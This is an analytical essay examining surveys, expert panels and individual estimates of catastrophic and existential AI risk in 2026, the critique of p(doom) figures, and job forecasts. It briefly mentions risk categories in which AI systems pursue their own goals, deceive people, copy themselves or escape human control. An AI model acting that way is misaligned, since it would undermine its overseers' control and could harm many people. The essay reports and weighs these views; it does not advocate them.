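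The warnings of September 2026 revived the argument. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while executives grow rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says that the industry imposed the story of extinction, and that critics should attack how it frames the debate rather than its probabilities. The industry may profit from the fear, but Ball's own history of the idea makes it harder to accept that the industry invented it. The early advocates he names include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

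There is also little evidence that one concern crowds out the other. The UCL team measured what researchers worry about, not how governments divide their time. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers had turned away from existential risk by the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. Brookings welcomes this shift and, like the UCL team, wants most effort to go to urgent problems, but it also says that policymakers need to understand the existential threat as AI systems become more general.

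### Does the conclusion follow from the survey?

A question that allows one main worry will produce small percentages whenever people have many to choose from. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers, inequality in 3.8% and damage to the environment in 1.3%. Even malicious use, the most common worry, appeared in only 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues rightly don't conclude that the field takes inequality or environmental damage lightly, and the figure for existential risk is no better reason to conclude that it takes extinction lightly.

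Misinformation appeared in 8.8% of the written answers to the open-ended question, but 77% of respondents chose it from a list of harms in the team's closed question. Most of the people who thought AI could do harm in this way had therefore written about something else. The same could be true of extinction, although the data don't show how many respondents would have called it a real possibility.

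Some who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of a catastrophe. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), two journalists say that they ask almost every AI leader in private which AI risk worries them most, and that nearly all name a deadly engineered germ that spreads too quickly to stop. A terrorist releasing such a germ would count as malicious use under the UCL definitions. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* likewise reports that many researchers see the danger of nuclear war less in AI turning on humanity than in people using AI to wipe out their enemies. Others clearly meant something milder. In the malicious-use answer that the UCL team quotes, the respondent rules out rogue superintelligence and complains about people exploiting far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

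Answers can also depend on the time frame a person has in mind. Stuart Russell, whose argument AI Impacts put to its respondents, believes a future AI could kill everyone. But he thinks human misuse is the higher risk "in the next year or two", according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. He could therefore have honestly answered "misuse" if the UCL team had asked him for one worry.

Karanam says the value of the UCL answers doesn't lie in prediction. That is sensible, but it means the 3% can't count as evidence that extinction is unlikely. The answers also don't show that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it, as O'Donovan and colleagues claim they do. Thousands of people named different worries, which shows that they disagree with one another, but each of them might still be quite sure.

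Nature reported the 3% figure in a feature on 21 April 2026, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The post's title goes beyond the finding, which covers only the worries that people chose to write down. Karanam had been more careful, writing that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. On the choice of method, the UCL paper refers readers to a response by Katja Grace of AI Impacts.

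Another objection is that many researchers have never examined the case for extinction. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Intelligibberish reports that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that advanced systems will try to preserve themselves and gather resources whatever their goals are. Not knowing the theory may explain why some experts aren't worried, or those who were already worried may be the ones who read about it. But 78% of the same experts agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many who hadn't heard of the theory still took the danger seriously.

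The policy conclusion follows only if what most people worry about is also what deserves attention. Price and Connelly (2023) made this point in *Nature and the Machines*, arguing that the Nature editorial had ignored the consequences of being wrong. A town council should inspect the dam above the town even if few residents worry about it and many worry about traffic.

If public concern should set the agenda, as the UCL team proposes, extinction may now belong on it. Kommersant's *Politico* reports a poll of about 2,100 American adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, in which 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. The pollsters named the danger themselves and asked about it days after well-publicised warnings, which probably raised the figure. But the UCL team's evidence of what the public cares about also came from a list somebody else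 had written, and was three years old by September 2026.

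## The case that several kinds of catastrophe are likely enough to act on now

One view is that AI could do enormous damage in several ways within a few years, so governments can start addressing all of them without first settling which is the "real" danger. People who argue over whether extinction or present harms deserve attention usually assume instead that concern about one takes attention away from the other. The best evidence for the first view comes from the MIT Delphi study, whose experts on average gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions. The 18 include AI-assisted weapons, systems that pursue their own goals, and inequality and unemployment.

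The risks also share causes, so there is less need to choose between them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's working paper, points out that a single AI model can help with a cyberattack, write disinformation and speed up weapons research, so a safeguard built into the model could reduce all three dangers. Competition between developers is another shared cause, because companies that fear losing a race may spend too little on safety. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, calling this competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

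### How the panel worked

The team recruited experts by emailing people from its own database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a self-nomination form, and approaching others through professional networks. The first two methods produced 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys, a response rate of 20%. The team couldn't track response rates for the other two. To qualify, people needed either two years' relevant work or three substantive publications on AI risk or governance, and 228 of the 272 who qualified had both. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

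The 24 risks come from an MIT catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Each of the 272 experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Suppose she put 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points on them. Her probability of catastrophe would be 20%. Her average severity, on a scale where negligible is 1 and catastrophic is 5, would be:

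0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.45

The team averaged both numbers across everyone who rated the risk. Risks can rank differently on the two averages, because a risk that is very likely to do substantial harm may have a high average severity but only a small chance of catastrophe.

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short, and admits that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

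The first round took place in September 2025. Before revising their ratings in October and November, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, the panel's comments, and a language model's summary of those comments. Their earlier answers were already filled in on the form. Of the experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

### The probabilities

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
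|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | – | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |
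| Environmental harm | 34 | – | Above 12% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | – | Above 11% | 11% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system acting against its owners' wishes. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only people using AI as a weapon. A terrorist attack with a virus designed with AI's help could fall into either category, so the two probabilities partly include the same disasters.

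The order of the top risks is uncertain, because the published intervals for four leading risks overlap heavily and the average severities of the top five differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. The paper highlights the five risks with the highest average severity, which aren't the five most likely to cause a catastrophe. NDTV Profit listed these five in order of probability, with false information fifth, but the experts gave both AI pursuing its own goals and governance failure (about 14%) a higher chance of catastrophe than false information.

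These figures are means, so a worried minority may have raised them considerably. The paper says its experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. One put 40% on a catastrophe from governance failure. Another thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk concerning AI systems' own welfare amounted to nothing.

The 18 figures can't be combined into one total, because the risks overlap. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they were 18 descriptions of the same disaster, the chance would be 10%. The team didn't ask where the true figure falls between 10% and 85%.

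### What mitigation would change

The experts thought modest precautions would help with every risk. They estimated that such precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals by roughly half, and the chance from competitive dynamics by more than half. One panel member thought companies could calm the race with "very easy" steps, such as forming a jointly owned insurer to police one another.

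Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The last two are hard to fix by making AI models safer, because a model that works as intended can still replace workers or enrich its owners. The working paper therefore suggests competition policy and labour protections.

The drop between the scenarios is weak evidence that precautions would work. The same people rated both scenarios, and someone told to imagine that governments are making an effort will naturally give a lower number. One panel member noticed that the gap for overreliance on AI was about five points and wondered whether people were just subtracting a round number. The team didn't ask which precautions would work or what they would cost.

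The finding that all 24 risks stay above 5% even with mitigation is also somewhat suspect. One of the 24 is harm to AI systems themselves, which the severity scale didn't cover. The team left it out of its main charts because the experts hadn't known how to rate it. If even that risk is above 5%, the question format may be raising small estimates, as it could in the AI Impacts question with five outcomes.

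### What worries the panel most

In a separate question, every expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). "Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer agree on basic facts. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so even the leading concern was only about twice as popular as chance would predict.

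Weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power and dangerous capabilities are in the top five for both concern and average severity. Competitive dynamics ties for the highest severity score but isn't among the top five concerns, possibly because experts who worry about a race chose the harm they expect it to cause. False information is also in the top five for severity but not for concern. However, its definition covers only errors that AI spreads inadvertently, and two closely related risks are among the top five concerns. The largest reported mismatch is for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth in severity.

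Some of these differences come from who answered each question. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, but anyone could name any risk as a concern. Someone who studies privacy may worry about bioweapons without feeling able to estimate their effects. The severity ratings are therefore better informed, while the list of concerns better reflects what the whole panel thinks deserves attention.

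Deliberate misuse of AI also ranked first in the UCL survey, so the two results agree more than the headlines about them do. But the MIT panel gave AI pursuing its own goals about a one in six chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

### How large is a catastrophe?

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, and an outcome that reaches the top level in any one of them counts as a catastrophe. The top level includes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and a total surveillance state.

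One panel member showed how easily the financial threshold for a catastrophe could be met. If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 lost a year's work, the $100 billion in damage would count as catastrophic, the expert complained, even if society as a whole was flourishing. That loss is about $12.50 for each of the world's eight billion people, yet the scale puts it at the same level as human extinction. Judged by deaths alone, an engineered germ that killed 900,000 people would rank one level lower, as "severe".

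This matters especially for the 11% that the panel gave to inequality and unemployment. Employment isn't one of the ten areas of harm, so experts had to translate lost jobs into money, rights or something else on the scale. The 11% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of mass unemployment, and economists' forecasts are better evidence on that question.

Some experts seem to have added up many small losses as well. They divided $100 billion by five years to get $20 billion a year, and wrote that AI-assisted scams or cyberattacks had already passed that level, so they considered the catastrophe already under way. If everyone had reasoned this way, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks would have been close to 100%, not 21%. The average therefore combines answers from people who interpreted the question differently. Another panel member asked whether to count all the harm or only the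 extra harm compared with a world without AI, which would make a large difference for fraud and environmental damage.

The team had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after six experts tested the questionnaire. But "severe" losses still stop at $10 billion, so somebody who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose. The team accepts that the thresholds don't match across areas, and suggests that authoritarian lock-in may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They reply that any comparison of 24 risks needs a common scale, that they used the best one they could find, and that 10% is only a reference point. That is a fair reason to attempt the comparison, but readers still can't tell how much of the 21.5% concerns mass death and how much concerns money. The ratings are more useful for comparing risks that do similar kinds of damage than for comparing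 unemployment with bioweapons.

### How the meaning changed in the retelling

The blurring began with the universities' own publicity. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) quotes Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, as saying there is "at least a 10 per cent chance" of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The "or" makes this defensible, but a hurried reader could easily think each outcome has a 10% chance.

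NDTV Profit described the 21.5% as the chance of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous capabilities and mentioned mass casualties and financial losses, but not the harms to democracy or privacy. It also left out the condition that nobody takes further precautions. The same page linked to a story about an Anthropic researcher who said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. IDM gave the full definition, then set the findings beside an earlier forecast of about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. The panel had judged a far broader class of events than extinction, but readers might think it had found the same danger to be several times more likely and much closer.

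PPC Land used the study for the opposite purpose, to argue that the debate had focused too much on "science-fiction scenarios" while slower harms built up. The environmental and economic findings give that some support. But the risk with the highest estimated chance of catastrophe includes AI systems that deceive people and copy themselves, which is the sort of scenario PPC Land wanted to move away from.

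### Did the panel exaggerate?

The authors accept that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and most worried about the risks they specialise in. They chose specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. Specialist knowledge is a good reason to trust the panel's distinctions between risks, but not the overall level of its estimates.

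The authors defend the level of their estimates by saying that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". But that allows a tenfold difference, so an estimate of 20% would count as agreeing with a platform's estimate of 2%. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, about 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The stricter definition could explain most of that gap, though the tournaments also included different kinds of people.

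Conformity is another possible source of error, since the charts showed members where the group stood and the language model's summaries influenced which arguments they met first. The authors reply that anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with senior colleagues, and that discussion clears up disagreements caused only by misunderstanding. In the comments, one expert on overreliance wrote "I stand by my prior estimates", while another changed her ratings for competitive dynamics after reading what others had written. The panel stayed divided over the probability of catastrophe, so conformity can't have been overwhelming. The paper doesn't set first-round averages beside the final ones, which would show how far the group moved, but the team has published its data, so others could check.

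### Is 10% enough to act on?

Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that risks of this size would be considered intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The working paper makes the same argument and cites American guidelines for dam safety. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, and few people would live below a dam with a 2% chance of bursting each year. But engineers can inspect a dam and study others that failed. The panel's figures, as the paper says, summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies.

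The argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. If the panel overestimated the danger from AI-assisted weapons tenfold, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 2% over five years. That would justify considerable expense to prevent a disaster with a million deaths, but much less to prevent a $100 billion loss, because the expected loss would be $2 billion. The case for acting now is therefore strongest for risks that could kill many people, and for measures cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the danger is mostly financial.

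The study gives a further reason not to leave these measures to the companies. The panel rated AI users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but put most of the responsibility on governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. A company that slows down to make its system safer bears the loss itself, while other people get most of the benefit. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action won't be enough and calls for enforceable rules, with international coordination where one country's rules can't protect it from another's AI.

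## What prominent figures estimate, and the case that such percentages are not evidence

The percentages that most people heard in autumn 2026 came from individuals, not from panels or surveys. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with him and added a percentage. Others soon gave their own. Lambert (2026) remarks in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the views of AI risk that reached the masses were some of the most extreme.

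### Who said what, and by when

Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" above 10%, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a follow-up post, he called the risk from current models "low", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He instead fears superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. His figure therefore accounts for the chance that no such system appears within the decade. If he thought superintelligence had an even chance of arriving in that time, an overall risk of 10% would mean a 20% risk once it arrived.

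That evening the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he agreed. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". In October he gave the Guardian a range of 10 to 20% for the coming decades, according to the Chinese report *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* from DoNews.

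In the Palisade Research interviews, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also interviewed, put the chance at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports.

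Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave no number, but he said in a CNN article carried by Scripps News that he considered "literally everyone on the planet dying" the most likely outcome. His condition is in the title of the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a higher figure for a much shorter period. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes his estimate in full.

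| Person | Event | Deadline | Estimate | Condition or caveat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% | Fears future superintelligence, not current models | CBS News |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Says nobody knows how to estimate it | NDTV Profit |
| Geoffrey Hinton, October | AI causes human extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% | Says he isn't making a prediction | DoNews |
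| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | None | About half | None | Punto Informatico |
| Neel Nanda | AI causes human extinction | None | At least 10% | None | The Jerusalem Post |
| Nate Soares | Everyone on Earth dies | None | "The most likely outcome" | If someone builds superhuman AI | Scripps News |
| Buck Shlegeris | Misaligned AI ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | One year | "Maybe 20%" | None | Wennerberg |

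Only Hubinger's estimate and Hinton's first one are about the same event and have the same deadline. They aren't independent, because the interviewer asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure and he endorsed it as reasonable rather than making his own estimate.

The missing deadlines can change which estimate is more pessimistic. If Hubinger's risk stayed at exactly 10% per decade, the cumulative risk would reach 41% after 50 years and pass 50% after about 66. Irving, who set no deadline, might therefore be no more pessimistic than Hubinger, and Nanda might be less pessimistic. The constant risk is only an illustration, since most people who fear superintelligence expect the danger to peak around the time it arrives.

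Shlegeris's 20% can't be ranked against any of these estimates, because a war that AI started might end normal life for most people but leave nearly all of them alive. The same problem applies to the reference by Samuel Marks of Anthropic to extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within a few years, and to Paul Christiano's "meaningful risk" of losing control.

The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) makes Hubinger's deadline earlier, as the Los Angeles Times did in its summary, and attributes his figure to an Anthropic "whistleblower". Coxon had warned of extinction "by the end of the decade", which may explain the mix-up.

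Hinton's two answers are hard to reconcile. If he meant 10% for the next decade and also 10% for the next several decades, there would be no added risk after the first decade. He probably didn't intend that much precision. DoNews reports him saying that he gives a number to show that the risk is serious, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. He was replying to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had complained that the figure had no basis in science or research.

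Yet Hinton also told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. If nobody can make a sensible estimate, it is hard to see how he can rule out 1%. The most charitable reading is that he means nobody has good enough grounds to feel safe.

People who work in the laboratories know things that outsiders don't, but they also differ from outsiders in other ways. According to SMARTmania, Palisade admits that its interviews are unrepresentative, and they include a disproportionate number of people from safety teams. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspects that some of September's messages were marketing before the companies sell shares to the public.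 Marketing is a less likely explanation for Coxon's warning, because he resigned in order to give it.

### Experts who put other threats first

In November 2026, WIRED interviewed specialists in security, biology, economics and education. Most of them thought protective measures were falling behind the technology, but they named quite different dangers, according to a Romanian account of the interviews by Mediafax.

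Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, warned against using AI models to run nuclear systems, where an unreliable component could cause a catastrophic failure. Elsewhere she has pointed out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, which makes it hard for an AI to break in. Her warning is about operators installing the AI themselves.

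Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, named dangerous pathogens as a threat, because AI tools that help scientists plan experiments could also reduce the time and expertise an attacker needs. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, expects AI to give hackers a temporary advantage over the next few years, while defenders adapt. Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project was concerned about work, and cited a Stanford finding that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen 19% since 2022. She doesn't think whole professions have to disappear, but fears that the new jobs will lack the protections of the old ones. John DeNero, who teaches at Berkeley, worried about students who turn to AI before trying a problem themselves.

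In an interview, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, spoke about concentrated power and described the races between the United States and China, and between companies, as struggles for dominance. He has also warned of catastrophic risks from AI for years, as the Los Angeles Times notes. His example is a good reason not to divide experts into those who fear extinction and those who fear something else.

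ABC News's 16 September review, published by ABC11 as *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), found sharper disagreement about runaway AI itself. Peter Slattery, who helped lead the MIT Delphi study, said "I definitely lend credence to it", but was very unsure whether AI can keep improving itself. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning that vague instructions might next lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals.

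Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told ABC that existential risk gets media attention out of proportion to its likelihood. He argued that shortages of chips and good data limit how far models can improve, and he couldn't see a plausible way for one to improve itself beyond human control. He thought it "more plausible" that a malicious person would use AI to make a biological weapon. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) shares Das's doubt about self-improvement. He grants that AI already improves parts of the machinery behind it, but thinks sustaining an accelerating process without human direction is a radically different achievement.

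These objections address Hubinger's fear, which depends on self-improvement, but do little against estimates that include misuse. They also concern causes, so evidence can count for or against them. For example, Das and Klainerman would be shown wrong on a specific point if AI systems began to design better successors without human help.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

A broader objection is that nobody, insider or outsider, is in a position to put a percentage on extinction. Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan made the fullest case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), two years before the September warnings. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, so an official who acts on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. They then go through the three ways a forecaster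 could justify one.

The first is to count past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

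The Los Angeles Times reports that optimists point to earlier fears, such as overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, which came to little because people fixed the problems in time. These comparisons are also weak evidence, because anyone alive to make them can only cite dangers that humanity survived.

The second way is to calculate the probability from a theory of how the event happens. This works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but that estimate doesn't show whether such a system would escape control.

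That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The top quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, at least a hundred times what the bottom quarter of superforecasters gave. Few participants changed their minds, and the reasons the group wrote down were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

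Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whom to trust here, as they normally would. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common method, it takes about a trillion. So many are needed because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and luck on the other ninety-nine hides the difference.

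Those enormous numbers of questions are needed only when the forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, their scores are identical whenever the true chance is above 1%, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison, and about 100,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic score. If all the questions concern events with a chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, because the second forecaster would expect at least ten of the events to happen and only about five would. We could therefore detect, in principle, whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. But somebody would have to write those thousand questions, and skill at forecasting bank failures or freak storms may not carry over to AI.

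Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting. They say a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to choose the high end of her range.

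The last of these points is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report the average, about 5%. She isn't exaggerating, even though that is about fifty times her lower figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's final worry is how people use the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. But someone who counts every person who might ever live can make even a minute probability outweigh all other concerns, as in Pascal's argument for believing in God. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that just average researchers' estimates, and they criticise the AI Impacts survey by name. They accept some forecasts, such as those of AI's economic effects, which concern events that are neither unique nor rare, so a forecaster can build up a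 record.

In the CNN article, Khlaaf objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Hubinger's estimate is hard to disprove. A 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival, so ten safe years would hardly count against it. Soares's claim is harder still to test, since he sets no date and holds that a superintelligence would find methods nobody has imagined. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, explained to CNN how hard it is to get the steps of making a virus right. On Soares's view that hardly matters, because a superintelligence could use another method.

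### The replies

Several people answered Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks. The notes for the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuse them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something and needs no past cases. This criticism mostly fails to address their argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular estimates have too little support to justify a law.

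A better reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the need to judge how likely something is. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. On average, the measure pays for itself if the disaster has more than a 0.2% chance of happening. A government that rejects it because the danger is too remote is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if it never states a number.

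Sceptics make such judgements too. Das can't judge that extinction gets too much attention for its likelihood without some idea of that likelihood. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions about AI are guesses, and has written that they vary so widely "because we are clueless". She still thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which would make the highest optimistic estimate about 0.015%.

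Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and so had a stake in the matter, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that numbers reveal disagreements that phrases such as "very unlikely" conceal. She also suggests asking how an estimate would change if a particular event happened first. In her example, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand.

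Those figures can't all be right. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by one in a thousand, is one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely" and "somewhat worrying". Estimates like these also partly meet Khlaaf's demand, because people would still be alive after a cyberattack to compare the estimates with what happened.

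Hickman's example of a successful forecast is less convincing. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. But the forecasters had many past invasions to draw on and could watch troops gather at the border.

### What is left of the objection

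Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a percentage gains little authority from the person who states it. Hubinger's figure isn't a measurement, so anyone who wants to know whether the true figure is 10% or 0.1% has to examine his reasons, especially whether AI systems can really take over their own improvement. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors have spent their careers disputing environmental doom, likewise recommends that people who encounter any precise-looking claim about catastrophe examine how the disaster would happen and the assumptions behind the arithmetic.

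How much the unreliability matters depends on how much it costs to act. In the $10 billion example, both medians from the 2022 tournament, 3% and 0.38%, would exceed the 0.2% threshold if they applied to that disaster, so the disagreement between the two groups would not change the decision. If the measure cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and only the higher median would justify acting. For something as expensive as halting AI development, the decision may depend on estimates that nobody can defend.

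The argument for doing less is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, saying these restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment under the essay, Englander asked how they could know that if forecasts about extinction are so unreliable. The wider view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, provides part of the answer, but critics dispute that view too.

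They also leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think whoever wants to restrict freedom must prove the case. That is a political principle, and a reasonable one for most laws, but with extinction it means waiting for proof that may come too late, as they admit at the start of the essay. They favour policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Englander accepted that, but thought the policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

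## What economists and AI specialists expect for jobs

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections don't apply to forecasts about jobs, because anyone can check those forecasts against the US government's monthly employment figures. In a detailed 2026 study, the typical economist expects AI to become much more capable by 2030 but expects only modest changes in how many people work.

### What counts as a threat to jobs

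AI can take over a task without eliminating anybody's job. An accountant whose software prepares the tax returns may spend the day advising clients instead, or her firm may cut its prices and win more customers. The total number of jobs falls only if people lose more work than they find.

Even then, the unemployment rate may hardly rise. It is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one, so it leaves out people who give up looking. They instead lower the labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

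Suppose 620 of 1,000 adults are in the labour force and 31 of them are looking for work, so unemployment is 5%. If 60 workers lose their jobs and don't look for new ones, the labour force shrinks to 560 and unemployment is 31 ÷ 560, or 5.5%. The rate has risen by only half a percentage point even though about one worker in ten has lost a job.

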